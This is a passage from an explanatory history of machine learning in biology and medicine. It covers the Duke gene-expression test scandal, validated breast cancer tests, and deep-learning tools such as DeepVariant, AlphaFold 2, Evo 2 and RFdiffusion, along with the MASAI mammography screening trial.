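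In the published gene list for another drug, cisplatin, nearly every gene was one row off from the one the software had selected. After correcting this error, Baggerly and Coombes could account for 41 of the 45 entries. The Duke group had cited the other four, which are involved in DNA repair, as evidence that the result made biological sense. Two of those four could not have come from the data, because the microarray did not measure them. For a third drug, cyclophosphamide, a published test on patients had an AUC of 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the calculation as closely as they could, they got 0.348, which is worse than guessing. The drug has no direct effect on cells in a dish, because the body first has to convert it into its active form, so those cells could not have shown which patients would respond.

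By then Duke was using the tests to choose chemotherapy for patients in three clinical trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) lists 56 patients in the breast cancer trial and 47 and 24 in the two lung cancer trials. Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after the National Cancer Institute raised concerns, and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly found that every sample in a newly posted validation set was mislabelled, and sent Duke a report. University leaders did not give it to the reviewers because they feared it might bias them. The reviewers called the approach "viable and likely to succeed", but wrote that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to repeat them. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

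More than 30 statisticians and bioinformaticians then wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute to urge a suspension of the trials, as Leonard recounts in a presentation of *Evolution of Translational Omics*. Duke suspended them again in July 2010. The decisive evidence was the original laboratory measurements for the cisplatin test, which a Duke statistician found. They differed from the figures the researchers had given the National Cancer Institute, and with the correct figures the test no longer predicted anything. Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010 and the third in February 2011.

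Potti resigned in 2010, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), Potti reversed the recorded responses of 24 of 133 patients in one dataset and switched the outcomes of 46 of 89 samples in another, which made the predictions look more accurate. A grant application claimed that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. Retraction Watch's *It's official* (2015) reports more than ten retractions and multiple settled lawsuits.

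A correct cross-validation would not have exposed altered data. The Institute of Medicine also criticized how Duke had developed the tests. The researchers had not finalized the formulas before evaluating them, and had never tried the cisplatin test on lung tumours before using it to choose treatment for people with lung cancer. Duke later surveyed 162 investigators who had worked on 40 of Potti's papers, and none had asked for a retraction before the university contacted them.

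### Tests that held up in breast cancer

Several gene-expression tests were on sale by 2012, and some have since passed much stricter trials. The most successful tests help women with early breast cancer decide about chemotherapy. After surgery, most women whose tumours respond to hormones stay well with hormone-blocking drugs alone. Chemotherapy prevents some relapses but has serious side effects, and doctors used to give it to many women who did not need it.

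Oncotype DX measures 21 genes in stored tumour tissue and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. It uses a different laboratory method from a microarray, but its formula is the same kind of weighted sum. Soonmyung Paik and colleagues fixed the formula first, then tested it on tumours from 668 women in an earlier trial. In 2004 they reported that the cancer had spread to other parts of the body within ten years in 6.8% of women with low scores and 30.5% of those with high scores.

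That result showed that the score predicted relapse, but not that women could safely use it to decide to skip chemotherapy. The TAILORx trial tested this by randomly assigning 6,711 women with scores from 11 to 25 to hormone treatment with or without chemotherapy. Joseph Sparano and colleagues published the results in 2018. After nine years, 83.3% of the women without chemotherapy were alive with no invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who had it. The difference was well within the margin the researchers had set in advance. However, women aged 50 or younger with scores of 16 or more seemed to benefit from chemotherapy.

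The other large trial, MINDACT, tested MammaPrint, which uses 70 genes. Its researchers enrolled 6,693 women and assessed each one's risk both with MammaPrint and from standard features such as tumour size. For 1,550 women, the standard assessment indicated a high risk and MammaPrint a low one, and the researchers decided at random which result to follow. Fatima Cardoso and colleagues reported in 2016 that 94.7% of the women in this group who went without chemotherapy were alive after five years with no distant spread. The lower end of the confidence interval was 92.5%, above the 92% the researchers had required.

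After eight years, 89.4% of those women were alive without distant spread, against 92.0% of those who had chemotherapy. Nearly all of the difference was among women aged 50 or younger, for whom it was about five percentage points. A third trial, RxPONDER, used Oncotype DX in about 5,000 women whose cancer had reached one to three lymph nodes. Chemotherapy made no clear difference in women past menopause, but in those who had not reached it, five-year survival without invasive cancer rose from 89.0% to 93.9%. Part of the benefit in younger women may come from chemotherapy shutting down the ovaries rather than acting directly on the tumour. Either way, the tests are more reliable guides to treatment for older women than for younger ones.

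MammaPrint initially looked no more promising than many tests that failed. Its developers chose the 70 genes from thousands, using tumours from only 78 women. The Duke method attracted more excitement at first, and *Discover* magazine named it among the top six genetics stories of 2006. Inflated expectations of computational medicine therefore predate ChatGPT by at least sixteen years. At Duke, work by outside statisticians and the original laboratory records eventually showed that the expectations were inflated, but only after more than a hundred patients had enrolled. For the breast cancer tests, researchers fixed the formulas early and then tried them on thousands of women whose data had not been used to choose the genes.

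## Deep learning for genomes, protein structures and medical images, from 2015

The gene-expression classifiers used measurements that biologists had already defined, one number per gene. Some earlier networks had taken raw DNA sequence as input, but in the 1993 study by Craven and Shavlik, a network did better with statistical measures that biologists had devised. From 2015, networks with more layers and far more training data began to outperform methods that relied on such hand-made features. Researchers call this approach deep learning because the networks have many layers, each of which works on the output of the one before.

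### DeepBind

DeepBind, which a group at the University of Toronto published in 2015, predicts how strongly a particular protein attaches to a stretch of DNA or RNA. Biologists usually described such binding sites with a position weight matrix, like the intron table in the first section. DeepBind also uses small tables of weights, called detectors, but it learns several at once, together with a network that combines their results. *Enhancing the interpretability of transcription factor binding site prediction using attention mechanism* gives two advantages of such networks: they need no hand-made features, and they can learn biologically meaningful patterns.

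DeepBind is a convolutional neural network, so it slides each detector along the sequence and scores every position. Suppose a detector adds 1 for each letter that matches TGA and subtracts 1 for each that does not. The table shows the result of scanning TGCTGA with a learned cutoff of 2.

| Step | TGC | GCT | CTG | TGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector score | 1 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Subtract the cutoff | −1 | −5 | −5 | 1 |
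| Replace negatives with 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network passes on the highest value, 1, and can also use the average, 0.25. Adding a letter to the front of the sequence would move the match one place, but the highest value would still be 1. In the 1982 perceptron, the same shift would have paired nearly every letter with the wrong weight. The detectors start with random weights, and backpropagation adjusts them along with the rest of the network.

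DeepBind's developers tested it on a public benchmark of 86 mouse transcription factors. Experimenters had measured each protein's binding on two chips, each with a different set of about 40,000 DNA sequences. A program trained on the results from one chip had to predict the results from the other. DeepBind did better than all 26 methods in the original comparison.

Binding in living cells is harder to predict, because other proteins affect which sites are accessible. For 137 transcription factors, the developers measured how well each model distinguished real binding sites from shuffled sequences. The AUC averaged 0.78 for a single position weight matrix, 0.82 for five matrices combined and 0.85 for DeepBind, all trained on 500 sites per experiment. When DeepBind was trained on all the remaining sites, typically many thousands, its AUC reached 0.90. The matrix software could not process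 that many sites, so much of DeepBind's advantage came from using more data.

High scores were sometimes possible without any learning. In one test on RNA from cells, ranking the sequences by how little G they contained gave an AUC of 0.95 for the protein QKI. DeepBind did better than such letter counts for only eight of the RNA-binding proteins tested.

A trained model can also estimate the effect of a mutation. The user changes one letter of the sequence, runs the model again and compares the two scores. For the gene that encodes the LDL receptor, which removes cholesterol from the blood, several mutations known to cause inherited high cholesterol lowered the predicted binding of the transcription factor SP1. Researchers still use DeepBind to annotate sequences quickly. *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations* describes running nine DeepBind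 models on the whole mouse genome in about 11 hours on 64 processor cores.

### DeepVariant

People inherit two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent. At a given position, both copies may match the reference genome, one may differ, or both may differ. Software called a variant caller works out which from the sequencing machine's reads. Between 0.1% and 10% of the letters in the reads are wrong, depending on the machine, so a letter that differs from the reference may be a real variant or an error.

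Variant callers already used machine learning. GATK, a widely used program, combined logistic regression, a hidden Markov model, naive Bayes and a final filter built on features that experts had designed. It also assumed that errors in different reads are independent, which researchers knew to be false. Researchers had to retune such programs by hand for each new kind of sequencing machine. In *Creating a universal SNP and small indel variant caller with deep neural networks*, Poplin, Chang and colleagues (2018) replaced this collection of models with a single convolutional network, DeepVariant.

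DeepVariant turns the reads around each possible variant into a picture 221 pixels wide and 100 high. The top five rows show the reference genome, and each row below shows one read. The amount of red in a pixel represents the letter, green represents the quality of the measurement, and blue represents the DNA strand. Letters that match the reference are dimmer. If about half the reads have a bright pixel in the middle column, the person probably has one normal copy and one variant. The network returns the probabilities that the person has zero, one or two copies of the variant. Its developers took a network designed for classifying photographs and, in most experiments, started training from the weights it had learned on photographs.

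Older methods still handle some of the steps. First, a hidden Markov model with fixed parameters and an alignment method related to Needleman–Wunsch adjust the positions of the reads. A simple rule then picks the candidate positions, based on the number and share of reads that differ from the reference.

In May 2016, DeepVariant won an award for its accuracy on single-letter variants in a contest sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration. Poplin and colleagues had trained it on one woman's genome, and the contest tested it on a man's genome whose correct variants they did not know. The table gives the total number of missed and false variants on that genome. The numbers come from a later comparison in which DeepVariant's developers ran the other programs themselves.

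| Program | Single letters | Insertions and deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVariant, rewritten version | 1,104 | 3,548 | 4,652 |
| DeepVariant, 2016 contest entry | 2,564 | 6,373 | 8,937 |
| Strelka | 3,988 | 5,543 | 9,531 |
| GATK | 34,309 | 7,088 | 41,397 |

The version of DeepVariant that Poplin and colleagues submitted blind to the contest was only slightly ahead of Strelka, and behind it on insertions and deletions. They rewrote the program after the contest, and they emphasize that it then made less than half as many errors as the next best program. On a second, artificial test genome, the rewritten version made 18% fewer errors than Strelka.

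The stronger argument for DeepVariant is that it adapts easily. On one type of data, only 8% of the candidate variants were real. After retraining, 99.7% of the variants it reported were real, though the share of real variants it found fell from 91.9% to 89.3%. A model trained on human data did slightly better on a mouse genome than one trained on mouse data, probably because the human training data has much better labels.

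### AlphaGenome

More than 98% of observed human genetic variation lies outside protein-coding sequences. Variants there can change how much RNA a cell makes from a gene, or how it splices that RNA. DeepBind could estimate one such effect at a time, the binding of a single protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts thousands of such effects together (Avsec, Latysheva et al., 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*).

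AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and returns 5,930 tracks for humans or 1,128 for mice. A track is a series of predicted values along the DNA for one kind of experiment in one kind of cell, such as how much RNA liver cells copy from each position. Other tracks cover splice sites, the binding of transcription factors, and which distant stretches of DNA touch inside the cell. Its convolutional layers detect local patterns. Its transformer layers, which are also the main component of large language models, then combine information from distant positions.

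As with DeepBind, users estimate the effect of a variant by comparing the predictions with and without it. Avsec and colleagues tried this on a small insertion, found in patients with a form of leukaemia, that lies 7,500 letters from the gene TAL1. The model predicted that the mutation would make the gene more active. By changing nearby letters one at a time, they traced the prediction to a binding site that the mutation had created for a protein called MYB. Experimenters had reached the same conclusion in 2014, so this tested the model against a known result.

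In the conference talk *AlphaGenome*, Kosiorek points out that the model learned from only two independent examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. The developers trained versions of the model on three-quarters of the genome and tested them on the rest. These versions beat the best existing models in 22 of 24 track comparisons. The final model matched or beat its rivals in 25 of 26 variant comparisons.

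AlphaGenome's lead varied between tests. On variants known to raise or lower a gene's activity, it predicted the direction of the change for 41% of them at a confidence threshold that gave 90% accuracy, compared with 19% for its predecessor, Borzoi. For harmful variants that lie deep inside introns or leave the amino acid unchanged, AlphaGenome scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.64 for Pangolin, a smaller model that specializes in splicing. AlphaGenome lost only one splicing comparison, to Pangolin.

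Outside researchers have also found cases where smaller models do as well or better. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* reports that Pangolin and another model together outperformed AlphaGenome on variants from ClinVar, a public database of variants and their medical significance. The two models took 10,000 letters of DNA as input, one-hundredth as many as AlphaGenome. However, they used AlphaGenome's method of turning predictions into a score, and this was the only task on which the researchers could test it.

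Predicting how gene activity differs from one person to the next is harder. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested AlphaGenome on this task for 300 genes, using data from 953 people. Its predictions rose and fell with the real values in 72% of 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, and tended to move in the opposite direction in the rest. For Enformer, an older Google DeepMind model, the figure was 45%. Random forests and a form of linear regression did better on average than both, but unlike AlphaGenome, they had been trained on measurements of the same genes in other people. Google DeepMind's terms did not allow Shen to retrain AlphaGenome.

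Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that the model has difficulty with DNA that acts on a gene from more than 100,000 letters away. The model predicts effects inside cells but not diseases, which also depend on development and environment.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

The secondary-structure networks of 1988 and 1993 labelled each amino acid as helix, sheet or coil. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in a 2018 contest, used a convolutional network to predict distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 uses a single network that takes a protein's sequence and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

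AlphaFold 2 starts by collecting sequences related to that of the protein it is modeling. Programs including one from the HMMER package search several databases, the largest of which has 2.2 billion protein sequences sorted into about 66 million families. The related sequences form an alignment with one row per protein and one column per position. If researchers know the structures of similar proteins, AlphaFold 2 can use a few of them as templates.

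The network then works with two tables of numbers. One, the alignment table, has an entry for each amino acid in each related protein. The other, the pair table, has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein of interest, and each entry comes to represent how its two positions relate in space.

AlphaFold 2 passes information from the alignment table to the pair table when two positions change together. In the earlier example, positions 30 and 100 always hold one large amino acid and one small one, a link that profile hidden Markov models miss. If large counts as +1 and small as −1, multiplying the two numbers gives −1 for each of the four proteins, for a total of −4. If the two positions varied independently, the products would tend to cancel out. AlphaFold 2 does a similar calculation with many learned numbers per amino acid and uses the result to update the pair table.

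The entries in the pair table must also be consistent with one another. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The network therefore uses the A–B and B–C entries to update the A–C entry, and does the same for every other set of three. The pair table also influences which positions the network compares in the alignment table. This exchange between the tables takes place in each of 48 blocks of layers, which Jumper and colleagues call the Evoformer.

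The structure module converts the result into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly calculates how to move and turn each one. It does not force neighbouring amino acids to stay joined, so it can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small networks then set the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. An optional last step uses a physical model of the forces between atoms to repair impossible bonds, though it does not make the prediction more accurate.

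The network runs several times, each time with its previous output as additional input. To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures, one after every block. For a protein called LmrP, the network reached the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the helices and sheets almost to the end.

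The researchers trained the network on experimental structures released by April 2018. They used it to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the experimental ones.

Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction would score on a standard test of local accuracy. For pairs of atoms that are close together in the real structure, the test checks whether the predicted distance is within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms of the real one. If the real distance is 8 ångströms and the predicted distance is 9.5, the error of 1.5 passes two of the four checks, so the pair scores 50%. A pLDDT of 90 or more counts as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and below 50 as very low.

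### CASP14 and comparisons with experiment

CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, is a contest held every two years. The organizers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently determined but not yet published. This prevents the kind of data leakage that inflated the results of many gene-expression classifiers.

In the fourteenth contest, from May to July 2020, AlphaFold 2 competed against 145 other entries. The table shows the median error in ångströms over 87 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as separate units. The error is a type of average distance between predicted and real positions, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each domain.

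| Atoms compared | AlphaFold 2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| All atoms | 1.5 | 3.5 |

AlphaFold 2 typically placed a protein's backbone to within the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms.

The developers also tested AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures released after its training data ended. For 3,144 protein chains without a close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. This error was higher than in the contest partly because it was measured over whole chains, where a small error in the angle between two domains can put many atoms in the wrong place. On a larger set of 10,795 chains, the confidence scores were on average close to the real accuracy. Chains with an average confidence of 90 had a real score of about 89, though individual chains varied.

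Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues published an independent comparison of predictions with the original X-ray data for 102 proteins in *Nature Methods* in 2023. They used the original data because a published structure is itself partly an interpretation. Many predictions fitted the data very closely. But the median difference between prediction and published structure was 1.0 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6. Some parts predicted with very high confidence were clearly wrong. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses that still need an experiment when the details matter.

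*Fold or flop* reports that the AlphaFold database now has over 200 million predicted structures, but notes that pLDDT measures only local accuracy. Two domains can both have high scores even if their position relative to each other is wrong. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* links their award to AlphaFold 2's reliable predictions. David Baker received the other half for designing new proteins with computers.

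### What AlphaFold 2 does not predict

Many proteins change shape as they work, but AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one shape. It was trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the database of experimental results. In 2022 Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested it on 98 proteins that switch between two quite different folds, and 94% of its predictions captured one fold and missed the other. It gave moderate or high confidence scores to about three-quarters of the amino acids in the regions that switch, so users could not rely on low scores to reveal that there was another fold.

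AlphaFold 2 cannot predict what a drug does to a protein, because it accepts only protein sequences and structures as input, not drug molecules. It sometimes predicts the shape a protein has when something is attached to it, because proteins in that state are common in the training data. In the 2020 contest, it correctly arranged the amino acids around a zinc ion without representing the ion itself. AlphaFold 3 accepts small molecules, but even a correct predicted structure of a drug attached to its target does not show whether the drug will help a patient.

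Accuracy also falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond 100 brings only small gains. Jumper and colleagues found that predictions were much weaker for proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins.

### Why AlphaFold 2 is still a predictive model

AlphaFold 2 estimates the shape a protein already has, though it can seem to create something new because often nobody has seen the structure before. Similarly, when DeepVariant reports a person's genotype for the first time, it estimates something that already exists. In both cases the user supplies the input and wants the one correct answer, which an experiment can check. AlphaFold 2's output is much larger, with coordinates for thousands of atoms instead of one of three labels, but output size does not make a model generative.

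AlphaFold 2 is not generative in the technical sense either, because it does not sample varied structures from a distribution. Its developers trained five versions of the network, which can predict slightly different structures, but they use the confidence scores to pick the best prediction.

One part of AlphaFold 2's training resembles that of generative AI. Jumper and colleagues hid some of the amino acids in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, a task also used to train many protein language models. They did this to help the network detect which positions change together. A user of AlphaFold 2 still receives a structure, not new sequences.

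### The MASAI trial of mammography screening

Convolutional networks can also slide their detectors across X-ray images to find patterns that distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether a program could safely take over part of the work. The trial provides much stronger evidence than a test on stored images, because it measured what happened to women when radiologists used the program in ordinary screening.

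Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, where the trial's lead researcher works. The radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests.

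The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grow quickly between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported this outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (*The Lancet*, 2026). The table combines it with the trial's earlier results.

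| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of the cancers in the table that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without it. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, sensitivity was also higher with AI (71.1%) than without it (60%).

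The clearest result is that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. They also found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* also describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but the evidence for that is weaker. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse than two radiologists by this measure, but does not establish that it was better.

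The trial had only one round of screening, in one country, and results could differ with less experienced radiologists, according to AJMC, a US journal on managed care. It is also unclear how much the women gained from the extra detections. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others would probably have caused trouble later, and finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the same women at their next screening.

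## Generative models trained on proteins and genomes, from 2019

Most of the networks in the previous section learned from labelled examples, such as known structures or confirmed variants, but labels are scarce. Researchers have sequenced billions of proteins, but the public database of experimental structures holds only a little over 250,000 entries, according to *Expanding the Designable Landscape of Protein Interfaces through Computational Binder Design* (Sappington, 2026). From 2019, several groups trained large networks on the sequences alone by hiding part of each sequence and having the network predict it. Others trained networks to turn random noise into protein shapes.

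### Filling in hidden amino acids

The ESM models are protein language models trained to fill in missing amino acids in a sequence. A group at Facebook that included Alex Rives began the series in 2019.

During training, a program typically hides about 15% of the amino acids in a protein. The network estimates the probability of each of the twenty amino acids at every hidden position, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. In the earlier example of two touching positions, phenylalanine at position 30 always goes with alanine at position 100. If position 100 is hidden, a profile hidden Markov model doesn't capture this link and gives alanine a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 1. A network that has learned the link might give it 0.95, for a penalty of 0.07. Backpropagation reduces the average penalty, so the network learns such links without data on which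 positions touch.

Biologists can use the trained network to estimate whether a mutation is harmful. If it gives the normal leucine a probability of 0.6 and a mutant proline 0.003, the score is log₂(0.003/0.6), or −7.6, and the mutation is probably harmful. This is a log-odds score like those in the intron table, except that the probabilities depend on the rest of the protein. To generate new proteins with the same network, a program hides a few positions, fills them by drawing at random from the network's probabilities, and repeats this many times.

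The latest model in the series, ESMC, learned from about 2.8 billion protein sequences, according to Biohub (2026). Its companion, ESMFold2, predicts structures. AlphaFold 2 needs an alignment of related proteins, whereas ESMFold2 can use the numbers that ESMC calculates from a single sequence (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*). In Biohub's own tests, ESMFold2 without an alignment correctly predicted how antibodies attach to their targets more often than AlphaFold 3 did. Adding an alignment improved its results further, so ESMC does not capture all the information that an alignment contains.

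### Continuing DNA one letter at a time

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and its collaborators, reads DNA from left to right and predicts the next letter. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a version with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. They first trained it on stretches of 8,192 letters, then extended these to a million.

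The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its letters, each given all the letters before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × p(x₃|x₁,x₂) × …

Evo 2 is therefore a generative model in the technical sense. To write DNA, a program draws a letter from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and uses the model to calculate probabilities for the next letter. Each letter can depend on up to a million before it, compared with five in GENSCAN's exons and none in the intron table.

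To judge a mutation, a program calculates the probability of the DNA with and without it. If Evo 2 gives the G in a gene's ATG start triplet a probability of 0.96, and a C in that place 0.01, the change lowers the sequence's log₂ probability by 6.6 at that letter. It also alters the probability of every later letter, so the program compares the totals. Brixi and colleagues did this at thousands of gene starts. Mutations in the start triplet changed the probabilities strongly, and mutations in the region just before it, where ribosomes attach, also had an effect. The 1982 perceptron gave its largest weights to the same two regions, but unlike Evo 2, it learned from labelled gene starts.

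Evo 2 ranked fourth at telling harmful from harmless single-letter variants in protein-coding DNA from the ClinVar database, behind two specialized programs, AlphaMissense and GPN-MSA, and behind ESM-1b, a much smaller protein language model. It did better than the other models on insertions, deletions and variants outside coding regions, some of which the specialized programs cannot score.

Evo 2's abilities depend heavily on its training data. For safety, its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The model's probabilities then did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, and the human viral proteins it generated were essentially random.

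Brixi and colleagues also used Evo 2 to generate 250 versions of the small genome found in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. Annotation software found the expected number of genes in them, and AlphaFold 3 predicted that their proteins would fit together. Neither check shows that the DNA would work in a cell. Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, summarizes laboratory results for some other designs. The model designed genomes for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, after extra training on thousands of similar viruses. Researchers tested 285 designs, and 16 multiplied and slowed the growth of the intended bacteria. These genomes have only 11 genes. Researchers also used Evo 2 to design DNA that would be more accessible in one human cell type than in another, and 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

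### From noise to a protein shape

Diffusion models became widely known through image generators. To train one, researchers add random noise to real examples, which is easy even when creating an example is hard, and teach a network to predict the originals. To create something new, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove it a little at a time.

A small example shows why this takes many steps. Suppose the only real examples are the numbers 2 and 8, which are equally common. A program starts with a random value. At each step, it works out which original is more likely, moves towards its best guess, and adds a small random change. If the network was trained to minimize squared error, its best guess is the average of the possible originals, weighted by their probabilities.

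| Noise remaining (standard deviation) | Current value | Chance the original was 8 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.5 | 52% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 66% | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 98% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | almost 100% | 8.0 |

The first guess, 5.1, is unlike any real example. A program that stopped there would always produce something near 5. As the noise shrinks, one answer becomes much more likely than the other, and the value settles on it. Different random nudges would have led to 2.

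In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) applied diffusion to proteins. They took experimental structures, randomly shifted and rotated every amino acid over up to 200 steps, and trained a network to recover the original structure. When RFdiffusion generates a protein, its early predictions do not look like proteins because they average over many possible structures. Generating a chain of 100 amino acids can take as little as 11 seconds on one graphics processor.

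To design a binder, the user supplies the target protein's structure and marks the amino acids the new protein should touch. RFdiffusion then removes noise from the new chain while keeping the target fixed.

### Backbone, sequence and filter

RFdiffusion produces only a backbone, the path of the chain through space, without saying which amino acids would fold into it. Researchers therefore usually combine it with other programs:

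1. RFdiffusion generates a backbone that fits against the target.
2. ProteinMPNN, another neural network, proposes amino acid sequences for that backbone, typically eight.
3. AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure from each sequence. Researchers keep a design if the prediction is confident and close to the intended shape, usually within 2 ångströms.
4. Laboratory staff make the surviving proteins in bacteria or yeast and measure whether they attach to the target.

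Sappington notes that designers followed much the same logic for decades before deep learning, but had to test very large numbers of proteins. Success rates were generally below 1%, or even 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Watson and colleagues tested 95 designs against each of five targets, including the insulin receptor and a protein on the surface of the influenza virus. In a first screen, 19% of the designs bound at least half as strongly as a known binder, about a hundred times the rate of the group's older, physics-based method. They attribute a factor of ten to RFdiffusion and another factor of ten to filtering with AlphaFold 2, a predictive model. They also determined the structure of the best influenza binder by electron microscopy, and it differed from the design by only 0.63 ångströms.

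Later methods have higher rates. The table includes *Latent-X* (2025), from the company Latent Labs, and a contest described in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*. Mini-binders are small proteins.

| Method | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | Binding, five targets | 19% |
| Latent-X | Binding, mini-binders for five targets | 10–64%, depending on target |
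| ESMFold2 | Binding, mini-binders for five targets | 36–88% |
| ESMFold2 | Binding, antibody-derived designs | 15–29% |
| Contest entries, many methods | Growth of immune cells, one target | 5.9% overall, 0.6–38.4% by team |

The first four rows show the developers' own results, from tests with different targets and criteria for success. In the contest, entrants from 42 countries designed proteins for the surface of engineered immune cells. This task was harder because a design succeeded only if the cells multiplied in response to the target. The range of results between teams suggests that success depends a good deal on who uses the tools and how.

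Measurements of the same protein can vary greatly between laboratories. The Latent Labs team remade the best published binders from AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind system, and measured their dissociation constants, the concentration at which half of the target is bound. Lower values mean tighter binding. The team measured 458 nanomolar for a binder with a published value of 8.5, and 0.17 for another with a published value of 26. Ranking methods by figures from separate papers is therefore risky.

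### Predictors that design and a generator that predicts

Watson and colleagues built RFdiffusion from the trained weights of RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor similar to AlphaFold 2. This worked far better than training a new network for the same length of time. What RoseTTAFold had learned about realistic protein shapes was useful for both predicting structures and generating them.

AlphaFold 3 uses a generative method to make predictions. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as the successor to AlphaFold 2. Users can enter DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules as well as proteins. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* describes how a main network processes these inputs and guides a diffusion module that works on the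 atom positions. The inputs specify every atom, so the model only has to determine the positions. AlphaFold 3's users want every random start to lead to the same correct structure, whereas RFdiffusion's users hope for a different protein each time.

The change of method brought a new kind of error. AlphaFold 3 can give a neat but false structure to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Öz (2026) reports in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* that the model's developers called these "hallucinated structures". They can often be identified by their low confidence scores.

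BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2 to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. In ordinary training, the sequence is fixed and backpropagation calculates how to change the network's weights. BindCraft instead keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to change the binder's sequence, raising AlphaFold 2's confidence score for the binder attaching to the target. The search needs this guidance because a chain of 80 amino acids has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible sequences, far too many to try. Since one amino acid cannot change gradually into another, the program starts with mixtures, such as 60% leucine and 40% alanine at one position, and later settles on a single amino acid.

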